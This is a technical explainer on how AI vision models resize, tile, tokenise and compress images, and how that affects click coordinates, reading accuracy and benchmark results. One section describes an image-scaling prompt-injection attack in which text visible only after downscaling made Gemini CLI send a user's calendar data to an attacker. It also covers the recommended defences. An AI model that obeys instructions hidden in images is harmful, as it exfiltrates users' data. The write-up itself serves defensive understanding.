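Suppose Claude, on the standard tier, locates the total on the scanned A4 invoice at (700, 1,100). The resized page is 924 × 1,307 pixels, so the position on the original is X = 700 × 2,480 / 924 = 1,879 and Y = 1,100 × 3,508 / 1,307 = 2,952. A program that skips this conversion uses (700, 1,100) on the full-size scan, which is about 10 centimetres too far left and 16 centimetres too high on the printed page.

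A box drawn without the conversion is also too small, at 37 per cent of its correct width and height. If the program then crops the image to this box and passes the crop on to be read, the next step may accurately read the wrong part of the page.

Padding can cause a smaller error. Claude's servers pad the right and bottom edges until both dimensions are multiples of 28 pixels, so the resized page becomes 924 × 1,316. The padding doesn't move the top-left corner, and Anthropic tells developers to leave it out of the calculation. Using 1,316 instead of 1,307 would give the total a vertical coordinate of 2,932, which is 20 pixels too high on the page, or about half the height of the type.

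Guessing the resized dimensions is riskier. A developer who knows only the 1,568-pixel limit might assume that a 1,920 × 1,080 screenshot shrinks to 1,568 × 882, when the token limit reduces it to 1,456 × 819. For a button at (1,800, 1,000) on the screen, Claude would return about (1,365, 758). Converting that back to screen coordinates with the wrong dimensions gives (1,671, 928), which is 129 pixels too far left and about 72 too high. The error shrinks towards the top-left corner, so a quick test on a menu there might not reveal it.

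Anthropic's guide to computer use calls this mismatch the main cause of inaccurate clicks at high resolutions. It reports that accuracy drops significantly when screenshots exceed the limits, but gives no figures. A typical sign of the mismatch is that clicks all miss in the same direction. The guide recommends drawing the model's predicted clicks on the screenshot to see whether the model chose the wrong object or the program converted the coordinates incorrectly.

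The simplest fix is to shrink the screenshot before sending it, so that the server doesn't resize it. The exact dimensions are then known, and the program only has to convert the model's coordinates to screen coordinates. Shrinking is required for screenshots that a program returns through Claude's computer-use tool, because the server rejects oversized ones. On some Macs, the screenshot has twice as many pixels in each direction as the coordinate system that positions the mouse, so the program must also divide the coordinates by two. PDFs are harder to handle, because Anthropic converts their pages to images on its servers at a size the developer doesn't control.

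Switching models can break a program that relies on image coordinates. If the program sends 1,920 × 1,080 screenshots to a high-resolution Claude model, the coordinates need no conversion. After a switch to a standard-tier model, the same code gets coordinates that are about 24 per cent too small.

Other providers use different conventions. In its guide to computer use, OpenAI recommends sending screenshots at original detail and converting the coordinates if the developer has shrunk the image. Google's Gemini computer-use model reports positions on a 1,000 × 1,000 grid whatever the size of the image, according to AutoControl's *Coordinate-Space Mapping (Model Grid ⇄ Physical Pixels)*, the manual of an automation program. Because 500 always means halfway across, developers don't need to know the resized dimensions, but code written for pixel coordinates will misplace clicks unless they adapt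 it.

Converting coordinates correctly can't restore detail that resizing has removed. A checkbox 16 pixels wide on a 3,840 × 2,160 screen is about 5 pixels wide once the screenshot has shrunk to 1,280 × 720. Each pixel of error in the model's answer then becomes three on the screen, so an answer 3 pixels to the left or right of the checkbox's centre lands 9 pixels away on the screen, outside the box. For such targets, Anthropic suggests letting the model zoom in on part of the screen, making the controls larger or using the keyboard.

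### Text that appears after shrinking

Resizing also creates a security problem, because the smaller image can show something that the full-size one doesn't. Trail of Bits used image-scaling attacks for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI system processes for someone else. The user saw an ordinary picture at full size, but the smaller version contained readable text addressed to the model.

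This is possible because resampling gives some original pixels much more weight than others. In the thin-line example, bilinear resampling without smoothing gave half of the pixels no weight. A person looking at the full-size picture cannot tell which pixels will count, and their overall impression of it can differ greatly from the resized image.

The researchers demonstrated the attack on Google's Gemini CLI, a version of Gemini operated by typing commands. They had connected it to Zapier, a service that links apps, using a default configuration that approved Zapier's actions without asking the user. When the user uploaded the picture, the hidden text caused Gemini CLI to send data from the user's Google Calendar to an attacker's email address.

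The attack also worked on Gemini's web interface and API, Google's Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and the AI service Genspark. The researchers believe many other products are vulnerable. Gemini CLI offered no preview of the image, and Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size version, so users of either had no chance to notice the text.

These demonstrations show that the attack works on real products, but not how often it would succeed. The attacker has to match the image to a particular system's resizing method, so one picture is unlikely to work everywhere. The calendar theft also depended on actions being approved automatically. Later research suggests that getting a model to read hidden text is easier than getting it to act on that text. *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports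 an average attack success rate of 58.75 per cent on four commercial models, but its images changed the behaviour of web agents in only about 4 per cent of cases.

Trail of Bits advises developers to limit the dimensions of uploads instead of shrinking images. If a system must transform an image, it should show the user the version the model will receive, including in command-line tools and APIs. The researchers advise against relying on a supposedly safer filter, because the attack is not limited to the three common ones. Above all, they recommend that systems require the user's explicit confirmation before text in an image can trigger a sensitive action.

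The last recommendation seems the strongest, because it also covers instructions that are visible at full size. A preview helps only if someone looks at it, and nobody may be watching an agent that processes hundreds of images. A limit on upload size fails if another program shrinks the image first. For example, if a chat app reduces a photo to speed up the upload, the server receives a small image that already contains the instructions.

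It is unclear how the affected companies have responded. SecurityWeek's news report on the study, *AI Systems Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via Image Scaling Attack*, includes no reply from Google or Genspark. OpenAI's products were not on the list of affected systems, but GPT-6 Astra's default setting matches part of the advice because it keeps nearly all images at their original size and rejects those that are too large.

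## Resolution, tiling and the token grid

LLaVA-1.5 turns every image into the same number of visual tokens. Most newer models instead choose a visual configuration based on the image's dimensions, which consists of the internal image size, the division into tiles and the grid of tokens. Configurations change in discrete steps, so two images that look identical to a person can reach the model in quite different forms.

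### Growing grids and tiles

Some models use a grid that grows with the image. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL merges blocks of four 16 × 16 patches, so each token covers 32 × 32 pixels. *Loud and Clear* (2026), a study of document search, describes a processor of this kind that stretches or squeezes images as needed to make both sides multiples of 32 pixels.

An image 1,280 pixels wide and 815 high is resized to 1,280 × 800 when each side is rounded to the nearest multiple of 32, giving a grid of 40 × 25 = 1,000 tokens. If the image is one pixel taller, its height becomes 832 and the grid has 40 × 26 = 1,040 tokens. That is only 4 per cent more tokens, but text at the bottom moves down by about 32 pixels, a whole row of the grid. Text further up moves less, so the patch edges cut through letters in different places.

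Claude's grid also grows, but the servers pad the image instead of stretching it. By Anthropic's formula, an image 1,200 pixels wide gains a row of 43 tokens when its height goes from 812 to 813 pixels. The new row holds one line of image pixels and 27 lines of padding, and everything above it stays where it was.

The position of the patch edges can strongly affect accuracy on artificial images. In *Steal the Patch Size*, Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) asked models to count the squares in a coloured grid. Accuracy dropped sharply when the squares lined up with the patches, because each patch then contained a single flat colour and no edge.

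Other models cut the image into tiles. Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Not All Error Yields to Scale* that InternVL chooses the grid of up to twelve tiles whose proportions best match the image. It uses the image's area only to break ties. The software then resizes the image to fill the grid and uses 256 tokens for each tile, plus 256 for a thumbnail of the whole image.

A4 paper happens to lie close to a switching point. Its width is 0.707 times its height, and the nearest available grids have ratios of 2/3 and 3/4, with the midpoint at 0.708. A full A4 scan at 300 dots per inch is 3,508 pixels high and gets six tiles. Trimming seven lines of pixels from it, or 0.6 millimetres of paper, doubles the number of tiles:

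| Scan | Tile grid | Size after resizing | Tokens, with thumbnail | Height of 10-point type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,480 × 3,502 | 2 × 3 | 896 × 1,344 | 1,792 | 16 pixels |
| 2,480 × 3,501 | 3 × 4 | 1,344 × 1,792 | 3,328 | 21 pixels |

The twelve-tile limit is configurable. *R³Sieve* (2026) allows InternVL3.5 up to 36 tiles, or 9,472 tokens with the thumbnail. A higher limit makes more grids available and moves the switching points.

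The two designs respond differently to a larger image. When Zhao and Dang's team enlarged test images from 224 to 2,048 pixels, InternVL's tile count stayed the same for 70.2 per cent of questions, while the Qwen models' token counts grew 34- to 88-fold. Enlargement therefore gives a Qwen model a finer grid but often gives InternVL nothing new. A slight crop, however, can completely change InternVL's input.

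A few current models avoid these jumps by using a fixed number of tokens per image. Gemini 4 uses about 1,091 for an image of any size, according to measurements in *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe* (Shi, Gan and Jiang, 2026). The drawback is that a large page gets no more tokens than a small icon.

### One pixel across a boundary

Lin and colleagues use the term "visual configuration boundaries" for the image sizes at which the configuration switches. To test whether answers are less stable at these boundaries, they made two pairs of images from each source picture and asked the model the same question about all four. The images in each pair differed by one pixel in height or width. That pixel switched the configuration in the crossing pair but not in the control pair, which was nearly the same size as the crossing pair.

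A correctness flip is a change from a right to a wrong answer, or the reverse, between the two images of a pair. If *s* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the correctness-flip rate (CFR) over *N* pairs is:

CFR = (1/N) × Σ |s₁ − s₂|

The excess due to the boundary is the difference between the two kinds of pair:

Δ = CFR(crossing) − CFR(control)

For example, Qwen3-VL-8B had an excess of 6.25 percentage points on DocVQA, a set of questions about scanned documents. With 512 pairs of each kind, that is 32 more flips among the crossing pairs than among the controls.

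The researchers tested seven model checkpoints (saved versions of trained models) on four benchmarks. The average excess was 5.59 points. It was highest for documents (7.32) and text in photographs (6.62), and lower for charts (4.59) and general questions about photographs (3.84). Of the 28 combinations, 27 had a positive excess and one had none.

The average depends partly on small samples. InternVL3-8B had the largest excess, 10.47 points, but it was tested on only 22 to 95 pairs per benchmark, and none of its four results was significantly different from zero. Without the two InternVL models, the average is 4.9 points, so the effect does not depend on them. The figures also apply only to images at a boundary. With 32-pixel tokens, only about one in 32 one-pixel changes in height would cross a boundary, but resizing a screenshot from one common format to another nearly always does.

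The two images in a crossing pair differ in their pixels as well as their configuration. To separate the two effects, Lin and colleagues ran each crossing image under both configurations, using one model from each of four families. Changing only the configuration caused more flips than changing only the image, by 3.56 to 7.93 points depending on the model. How the model divides the picture therefore matters more than the tiny change in the picture itself.

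### Readable text that the model fails to use

In the one-pixel example described earlier, the picture showed the name "LOPEZ" with the number 24 below it. MiniCPM-V-4.5 answered 24 when the image was split into four tiles and 1 when it was split into two.

Once told to look below the name, the model read out "24" from the two-tile version. When the researchers gave it this transcription with the original question, it answered correctly.

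They repeated this kind of test on 300 errors that had disappeared when they changed the configuration but not the image. The prompts could describe the relevant field or its location but never gave the answer. A case counted as readable only if the model transcribed the whole target, including any sign or unit. The model did this in 178 cases (59.3 per cent). In the other 122, the detail may have been too small to read, or the prompts may not have been good enough.

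To see what went wrong in the readable cases, the team blocked the connections through which LLaVA-NeXT's language model uses the target region's visual tokens. As a control, they blocked the same number of tokens elsewhere in the same view and subtracted the effect. The table shows how often blocking the target disrupted the output.

| Configuration | Answering the original question | Reading the target when told to |
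|---|---|---|
| Gave the right answer | 82.1% | 71.8% |
| Gave the wrong answer | 38.5% | 74.4% |

A wrong answer may depend less on the target anyway, so the 38.5 per cent alone explains little. The second column is more informative because it shows that the same region remained usable under the configuration that caused the error. A finer measure, based on how much the blocking lowered the probability of the model's own output, gave the same pattern. These results support the idea that a switch can weaken the link between the question and the right part of the image. However, the team tested this on only one model, LLaVA-NeXT, which is old.

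With enough help, the models answered 173 of the 178 readable cases correctly, or 97.2 per cent. The help came in stages:

| Help added | Cases corrected so far |
|---|---|
| Asking the model to check its answer | 33 (18.5%) |
| Pointing to the relevant field or place | 65 (36.5%) |
| Having the model transcribe or describe the image first | 147 (82.6%) |
| Choosing the best of its transcriptions or excerpts | 173 (97.2%) |

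The final stage used human annotations or the correct field values to make the choice, and a case counted as corrected if any of the methods worked. Ordinary users therefore could not expect the 97.2 per cent success rate. The corrected cases make up 57.7 per cent of all 300 errors. The third stage is the most useful in practice, since anyone can ask a model to transcribe a receipt before asking for the total, but some of its prompts also named the relevant field, which requires knowing where the answer is.

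### Accuracy at twelve sizes

One-pixel tests isolate the cause but reveal little about larger changes in size. *Res-Bench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark first released in October 2025, uses 1,200 questions from 13 existing collections, all with original images of more than 1,344 pixels on both sides. The researchers shrank each image to twelve sizes, with the longer side running from 112 to 1,344 pixels in steps of 112, which gave 14,400 test items.

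Extra pixels helped much more with some tasks than others. In a straight-line fit to the results, scores rose by 37 percentage points per 1,000 pixels for reading text, but by 1.7 points for judging the general scene or style. GPT-4o's accuracy at extracting key information from documents rose from 1.6 per cent at 112 pixels to 71.0 per cent at 1,344.

To measure stability, Li and colleagues add up the changes in accuracy between neighbouring sizes, ignoring whether accuracy rises or falls. They call the total the absolute continuous error (ACE). Dividing it by the average accuracy gives the relative continuous error (RCE):

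ACE = Σ |Acc(next size) − Acc(this size)|

RCE = ACE / average accuracy

The accuracy of MiniCPM-o-2.6 rises from 0.363 at the smallest size to 0.585 at the largest. It never falls between sizes, so the steps add up to the total rise, and the ACE is 0.585 − 0.363 = 0.222. Dividing this by the average accuracy of 0.519 gives an RCE of 0.428.

This example reveals a weakness of the measure. MiniCPM-o-2.6 behaves exactly as one would want, improving steadily as the image gets sharper, yet its ACE is the third highest of the eight models. The lowest ACE belongs to mPLUG-Owl3, which has the lowest accuracy at every size and gains little from more pixels. Adding up only the falls in accuracy separates instability from improvement:

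| Model | Design | Accuracy at 112 pixels | Accuracy at 1,344 pixels | ACE | Sum of falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | Growing grid | 0.362 | 0.599 | 0.299 | 0.031 |
| Kimi-VL | Growing grid | 0.369 | 0.573 | 0.226 | 0.011 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | Tiles | 0.420 | 0.538 | 0.159 | 0.021 |
| InternVL2.5 | Tiles | 0.403 | 0.556 | 0.170 | 0.009 |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | Tiles | 0.363 | 0.585 | 0.222 | 0 |

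Li and colleagues conclude that models with a growing grid reach higher accuracy, while tile-based models are more robust. The accuracy claim holds for the two grid models against LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL2.5, though MiniCPM-o-2.6 beats Kimi-VL at the largest size. The robustness claim mostly reflects how badly the grid models do on tiny images. Judging only by how much accuracy falls, Kimi-VL is about as steady as InternVL2.5 and steadier than LLaVA-OneVision. With 1,200 questions, differences of a point or two may also be due to chance.

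### Results from newer models

*Res-Bench* tests old models, including two commercial ones, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, so the figures above should not be taken to describe current systems. Newer studies examine the same questions on later models, though mostly small open ones.

*Beyond Balanced Accuracy* (2026) supports the contrast between grids and tiles. It tested models on 7,284 images from drone inspections of power lines, varying the maximum number of pixels. The score of Qwen3-VL-8B, whose token grid grows with image resolution, varied by 10.78 points, while that of an InternVL model, which uses tiles, varied by 6.16. Although the InternVL model was steadier, Qwen scored 12.05 points higher at the normal settings and used 56 per cent fewer tokens.

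In *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026), shrinking the images lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's performance most and Llama-3.2-11B's less, while GPT-4.1's barely changed. Training on images of many sizes might explain GPT-4.1's stability, but this is a guess, since OpenAI has not published its training data.

*Can't Find Waldo* (Schild and de Melo, 2026) tested ten open models on 1,000 questions with images enlarged by factors of 1.5 to 6. Enlargement adds no information, so ideally the answers would stay the same. Qwen3-VL-8B kept on average only 68 per cent of its right answers, against 87 per cent for the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so newer models are not necessarily more consistent.

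Many wrong answers also became right in another version of the image. Llama-3.2-11B got about half the questions wrong at first, but it got only 11.4 per cent of all questions wrong in every version. Schild and de Melo infer that few errors reflect a real inability to reason. That seems too strong, because a model that gets many attempts at a question will sometimes get the right answer by luck, especially in a multiple-choice test.

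More pixels can make even a recent commercial model less accurate. Shi and colleagues asked models to find every copy of a given symbol in architectural drawings. On 14 large sheets, GPT-5.6 scored 0.89 out of 1 when the sheets were 1,600 pixels long, on a measure that penalises both missed symbols and false matches. It scored only 0.33 in its high-resolution mode with reasoning on, although each symbol was covered by more tokens.

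### Padding, super-resolution and training

If a model's token grid grows with image size, adding a blank border to an image gives the model more tokens but no new content. Li and colleagues tested this on images 448 pixels long, apparently with Qwen2.5-VL, since the starting accuracies match that model's scores. Accuracy rose from 0.532 to 0.553 when the images were padded to 896 pixels, but fell to 0.525 at 1,344 pixels. For images 224 pixels long, the best gain was 0.008. The paper describes the padding as white in one place but gives its pixel value as zero, which is normally black, in another.

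Li and colleagues suggest that too many blank tokens draw attention away from the picture. Schild and de Melo's results suggest that, for some models, long, thin images are a greater problem than blank tokens. Padding on two sides of the square lowered accuracy by at most 10 per cent, while padding in only one direction, which adds fewer tokens, lowered it by 5 to 18 per cent. Long, thin images are probably harder for the models because they were trained on few of them. Placing the picture in the top-left corner also gave worse results than centring it.

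Super-resolution uses another neural network to enlarge an image and fill in plausible detail. In *Res-Bench*, it gave these results:

| Starting size | Accuracy at that size | After super-resolution | With a real image of the larger size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 pixels, enlarged to 448 | 0.445 | 0.473 | 0.532 |
| 448 pixels, enlarged to 896 | 0.532 | 0.558 | 0.598 |

Super-resolution thus recovered between a third and two fifths of what a sharper original would have provided. This may overstate the value of the added detail, because padding the 448-pixel images to the same final size with a blank border did almost as well (0.553). Li and colleagues also did not test plain enlargement, which improved several models in Schild and de Melo's study when images were enlarged 1.5 times.

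The invented detail is also a risk. Schild and de Melo dropped super-resolution from their experiments after it produced false textures in preliminary tests, particularly in areas of fine detail. On a blurred invoice, a super-resolution network could turn an ambiguous digit into a sharp but wrong one, and nothing in the image would mark the digit as a guess.

Training on several sizes looks more promising, but the evidence is limited. Li and colleagues resized 628 spatial reasoning images to all twelve sizes and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B on the resulting 7,536 examples. Accuracy rose from 0.454 to 0.607 on questions about relations between objects, and from 0.486 to 0.508 on average over all tasks.

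Stability improved much less. The overall ACE fell from 0.224 to 0.220. The RCE fell from 0.461 to 0.433, mainly because the model became more accurate. For reading text, accuracy stayed at 0.540 and fluctuation increased slightly. The experiment did not include a model fine-tuned on the same images at a single size, so the gain may come from extra practice at spatial questions and not from the mixture of sizes.

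### Forcing one configuration

If switching configurations causes flips, using the same configuration for both images might prevent them. Lin and colleagues tested this on their crossing pairs, once with the smaller of the two configurations and once with the larger. The table shows changes from normal processing, in percentage points except for tokens.

| Model | Flips, smaller | Accuracy, smaller | Flips, larger | Accuracy, larger | Tokens |
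|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −3.32 | −0.34 | −4.05 | −0.02 | ±3.4% |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | −4.83 | −2.66 | −7.03 | +3.03 | ±37.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | −6.49 | −2.37 | −6.74 | +2.00 | ±24.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | −9.03 | −0.43 | −7.38 | +0.70 | ±44.2% |

Answers became more stable in every case, although a model that gives the same wrong answer to both images also counts as perfectly stable. Accuracy rose only with the larger configuration, and only in the three tile-based models, where that configuration supplies many more tokens. The accuracy gain therefore probably comes from the extra detail and not from the consistency.

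The test also used images that fit either configuration reasonably well. Forcing one tile grid on everything would distort a panorama or a till receipt, so the remedy is better suited to collections of similar images. Someone processing thousands of A4 scans with InternVL, for example, could pad or crop them all to the same dimensions, well away from the boundary at 0.708, and check on a sample which tile grid gives the best readings.

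For large images with small details, the sender can do the tiling instead. Shi and colleagues recommend cutting the image into views that overlap by the size of one object and never shrink the object below its size in the whole image. They suggest making each object about one and a half tokens wide, which is 48 pixels for GPT and Qwen models and 42 for Claude. This significantly raised the share of objects found in five of the ten combinations of model and data tested, at best from 0.62 to 0.90.

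Careless splitting can shrink objects or cut through them. Where the objects were already large, a common method that rescales every image to a fixed pixel size before splitting it shrank them and lowered the share found in 19 of 21 settings. Cutting an image into quarters without overlap sliced through 9 to 19 per cent of the objects. Even careful splitting can use many more tokens. One drawing of 11,236 × 7,698 pixels needed 20 views and about 49,000 tokens, compared with 2,500 for the whole sheet.

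## JPEG and other lossy compression

Lossy compression changes pixel values, so an image can lose detail even if its dimensions stay the same. JPEG is the usual cause. Most cameras save photographs in this format, and apps often convert other pictures to it before uploading them. JPEG works best on photographs, where colours mostly change gradually. It is less accurate on the sharp edges common in text, charts and screenshots.

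### How JPEG discards detail

The encoder, the software that writes the file, first converts each pixel's red, green and blue into one value for brightness and two for colour. Brightness is a weighted sum:

Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B

The two colour values record how far blue and red differ from this brightness. Apart from rounding, the conversion loses nothing.

Chroma subsampling comes next. People see fine detail in brightness better than in colour, so many encoders store colour at half the resolution in each direction, which leaves one pair of colour values for each 2 × 2 block of pixels.

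Suppose a chart has a red label, (255, 0, 0), on a green bar, (0, 130, 0). Both colours have a brightness of 76, so the letters differ from the bar only in colour. Where an upright stroke is one pixel wide, the encoder averages its colour with that of the green pixels beside it, turning both roughly the same brown, (127, 65, 0). Red letters on white stay more legible because their brightness still differs from the background's by 179 levels, although the strokes turn duller and the white beside them turns pink.

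The encoder then divides the brightness and colour values into 8 × 8 blocks and applies the discrete cosine transform to each one. This converts a block's 64 values into 64 coefficients, each giving the strength of one wave pattern. One coefficient represents the block's average, and the others measure patterns ranging from broad gradients to a fine checkerboard. This step is also reversible.

Most of the deliberate loss happens in quantisation. The encoder divides each coefficient *c* by a step size *s* and rounds the result to a whole number, which the decoder later multiplies by *s*:

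c′ = s × round(c / s)

Dividing a coefficient of 37 by a step of 16 gives 2.31, which rounds to 2 and is decoded as 32. A coefficient of 7 gives 0.44, which rounds to 0, so that pattern vanishes from the block. The zeros take up almost no space, which is why JPEG files are small. Rounding can also erase faint patterns that an attacker has planted, so some defences recompress images.

The quality setting, usually a number from 1 to 100, determines the step sizes. *RECAP* (2026), a study of visual reasoning, describes the damage as nearly imperceptible at quality 70, subtle but consistent at 30, and pronounced at 10.

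Steps are generally larger for fine patterns than for broad ones. This degrades thin lines, which need the fine patterns to stay sharp. The table shows the effect on a pale grey vertical line, one pixel wide, running through a white block. It uses the JPEG standard's example steps for brightness, which many encoders adopt.

| Version | Values of the eight pixels across the block |
|---|---|
| Original | 255, 255, 255, 230, 255, 255, 255, 255 |
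| Quality 50 | 253, 255, 255, 226, 255, 249, 255, 255 |
| Quality 10 | 255, 251, 245, 240, 240, 245, 251, 255 |

At quality 50 the line is still one pixel wide, with a faint ripple beside it. At quality 10 only two coefficients remain, the average and one broad wave. The line becomes a blurred band six pixels wide. A black line has coefficients about ten times as large, so it stays dark even at quality 10, with grey ripples around it.

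Small letters are more vulnerable to JPEG damage than large ones because JPEG's blocks are 8 pixels wide whatever the size of the image. The order of shrinking and compression therefore matters. In the A4 scan described earlier, 10-point type is about 42 pixels high at full size and 15.5 after shrinking for Claude's standard tier. If an app shrinks the scan first, the compression acts on letters only two blocks high, whereas shrinking after compression averages away some of the damage.

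### Why saving again adds damage

Saving a JPEG a second time with the same settings changes little. The coefficient of 32 is already a multiple of 16, so it stays at 32.

A different quality setting uses different steps. With a step of 22, dividing 32 by the step gives 1.45, which rounds to 1 and decodes to 22. After two compressions, the value is therefore 15 away from the original 37. Compressing 37 once, directly with the step of 22, would have given 44, an error of 7. Recompressing at a higher quality can't restore the original value, because the file no longer contains it.

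Cropping has a similar effect even when the quality setting stays the same. Trimming three pixels from the left edge makes the new blocks start three pixels further in, so each contains parts of two old ones. Their coefficients are no longer multiples of the old steps, and the encoder rounds them again. It may also encode the faint seams between old blocks as image detail. Trimming a multiple of 8 pixels from the left or top avoids this, though with the usual chroma subsampling it must be a multiple of 16. Resizing almost always disturbs the blocks.

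A photo that passes through an editor, a chat app and a website may be compressed several times, which is why Anthropic warns about repeated compression.

### Eleven codecs under heavy compression

*Benchmarking and Enhancing VLM for Compressed Image Understanding* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of vision-language models on compressed images. The test covered nine open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and more than a million images, compressed with 11 codecs (methods for encoding and decoding images) at four levels each.

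Three of the codecs are traditional: JPEG and the reference software for two video standards. Three are learned codecs, which are neural networks trained to reproduce the original pixels closely. The other five are generative codecs, which store very little data and fill in plausible detail when they decode the file.

The compression was extreme, with JPEG quality settings of 1, 3, 5 and 6, all below the level at which *RECAP* calls the damage pronounced. The results do not apply to an ordinary photo saved at quality 75.

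The table shows how many points out of 100 Qwen2.5-VL-7B loses on average when images are compressed. ELIC is a learned codec, and RDEIC and StableCodec are generative.

| Test | JPEG | ELIC | RDEIC | StableCodec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading text (OCRBench) | 33.5 | 8.7 | 40.0 | 66.2 |
| Mixed questions (MMBench) | 24.7 | 3.6 | 5.7 | 8.4 |
| Whether an object is present (POPE) | 18.4 | 6.0 | 6.1 | 9.0 |
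| Objects and scenes (SEEDBench) | 18.0 | 4.0 | 2.2 | 4.5 |
| Visual reasoning (GQA) | 13.3 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.8 |

Scores fell most on reading text with every codec in the table. GPT-4o, which the researchers tested only on reading, lost 27.7 points with JPEG and 55.7 with StableCodec. A generative codec can reconstruct a convincing street from very little data because many versions of a wall or a tree would look right, but if it replaces a digit with another plausible one, the text is wrong.

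However, the table exaggerates the weakness of generative codecs, because their files were often much smaller. In the detailed results for the older Qwen-Chat-7B, the text images took 0.53 to 0.62 bits per pixel with JPEG, 0.12 to 0.28 with ELIC and 0.03 to 0.11 with RDEIC, compared with 24 for an uncompressed colour image. At nearly equal sizes, 0.12 and 0.11, the model scored 336 out of 1,000 with ELIC and 327 with RDEIC. With RDEIC, it was slightly better at recognising text but worse at answering questions about documents and extracting key information from them.

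RDEIC had a clear advantage on scenes. Qwen-Chat-7B described photographs about as well from RDEIC files at 0.03 bits per pixel as from ELIC files at 0.10.

Larger models were not consistently more resistant to compression. With JPEG, the 7-billion-parameter Janus-Pro lost more points than the 1-billion version on all six tests reported for both. On POPE, the larger model lost 22.8 points and the smaller one lost 8.0. Among three sizes of InternVL3, the largest lost the least on POPE but the most on reading text. Points lost are an imperfect measure of fragility, since a model that starts with a higher score can lose more points. The models that did best on the original images mostly stayed ahead on the compressed ones.

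### Lost information and failure to generalise

Heavy compression can cause errors through information loss or because the damaged image is unfamiliar to the model. Zhang and colleagues estimated how much each contributes by fine-tuning the model's vision encoder on compressed images. If *X* is the original image, X̂ the compressed one, θ the model's parameters and θ* the best possible parameters for compressed images, then:

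Score(X, θ) − Score(X̂, θ) = [Score(X, θ) − Score(X̂, θ*)] + [Score(X̂, θ*) − Score(X̂, θ)]

The first bracket is the information gap, the loss that remains after the best possible training, and the second is the generalisation gap, the loss that training can remove. The table gives estimates of both gaps for a Qwen2.5-VL model. MS-ILLM is a generative codec.

| Test and codec | Original | Compressed | After fine-tuning | Information gap | Generalisation gap |
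|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE, JPEG | 86.2 | 49.9 | 79.4 | 6.8 | 29.5 |
| POPE, ELIC | 86.2 | 76.4 | 82.3 | 3.9 | 5.9 |
| POPE, MS-ILLM | 86.2 | 61.4 | 74.0 | 12.2 | 12.6 |
| SEEDBench, JPEG | 73.8 | 60.6 | 64.3 | 9.5 | 3.8 |
| SEEDBench, ELIC | 73.8 | 65.3 | 69.5 | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| SEEDBench, MS-ILLM | 73.8 | 56.1 | 58.6 | 15.3 | 2.4 |

Nobody can find θ* exactly, and better training might recover more. The estimates are therefore a lower bound on the generalisation gap and an upper bound on the information gap, as the researchers acknowledge.

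The largest figure, 29.5 points for JPEG on POPE, needs careful interpretation. POPE asks yes-or-no questions, half of which have the answer "yes", and uses F1 scoring, so always answering "yes" would score about 67. A score of 49.9 suggests that the model answered "no" far too often. Fine-tuning may have partly corrected that bias, which is easier than learning to recognise objects in a badly degraded image. On SEEDBench, which uses multiple-choice questions, fine-tuning recovered less than a third of the JPEG loss.

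### An adaptor for compressed images

Zhang and colleagues then built a single adaptor for several codecs. It is a retrained copy of the vision encoder that also receives a label for the codec and compression level. During training, the original encoder processed an untouched photograph while the copy processed a compressed version, and the team adjusted the copy to make the two outputs as similar as possible. They used more than 110,000 photographs of everyday scenes, compressed with three codecs at four levels each.

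The abstract reports improvements of 10 to 30 per cent, but gains that large occur mainly with JPEG compression. The table shows how many points out of 100 Qwen2.5-VL-3B lost on average to JPEG and how many the adaptor recovered.

| Test | Lost to JPEG | Recovered | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GQA | 14.3 | 11.6 | 82% |
| POPE | 17.8 | 12.6 | 71% |
| SEEDBench | 19.1 | 12.9 | 68% |
| MMBench | 28.0 | 14.9 | 53% |
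| OCRBench | 33.9 | 5.3 | 15% |

For ELIC, MS-ILLM and StableCodec, the average gain was below 4 points on each of these tests. The adaptor also helped with some codecs it was not trained on, but results with DiffEIC, a generative codec, got slightly worse on three of six tests.

The poor recovery of text fits the idea that heavy compression destroys letters beyond repair. It may also be due to the adaptor's training on photographs of everyday scenes, which contain little small print. An adaptor trained on receipts and forms might recover more text, so the information gap for text remains uncertain until someone tests this.

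The adaptor needs access to the model's weights, so customers of commercial models cannot add it themselves. It also works best when it is given the compression level. A JPEG file contains its step sizes, but re-saving the picture as a PNG discards them. Without compression-level labels, the average JPEG gain on SEEDBench fell only from 12.9 to 11.0 points, but the adaptor could make results worse on mildly compressed images.

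### Fonts, and an apparent gain from compression

Recognising a font depends on small details of the letters, even when the words are easy to read. In *Reading ≠ Seeing*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked models to identify the font, size, style and colour of text in 250 artificial images, with four possible answers to each question. They tested three of the models on JPEG versions of the images at quality 75 and 10.

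Gemini 3 Flash, the best model on clean images at 66.7 per cent, lost 10.2 points under JPEG compression. Colour recognition stayed above 90 per cent even under severe damage, so most of the loss must have come from the other three properties. The smaller Qwen3-VL-8B scored between 46 and 53 per cent under every kind of damage tested, including noise, blur and rotation.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the strongest models rely on fine details of letter shapes, which compression destroys, and that the best model on clean images may not be the most reliable in practice. The explanation about letter shapes is plausible. The claim about reliability doesn't follow from the JPEG scores, because Gemini 3 Flash still answered about 56 per cent correctly under JPEG compression, more than Qwen3-VL-8B did under any condition. Blur does support the claim, since it lowered Gemini's score by 17.3 points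 and removed its lead.

By contrast, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 53.5 to 61.8 per cent under mild JPEG compression. The researchers suggest that the compression smoothed away fine noise that had interfered with font recognition.

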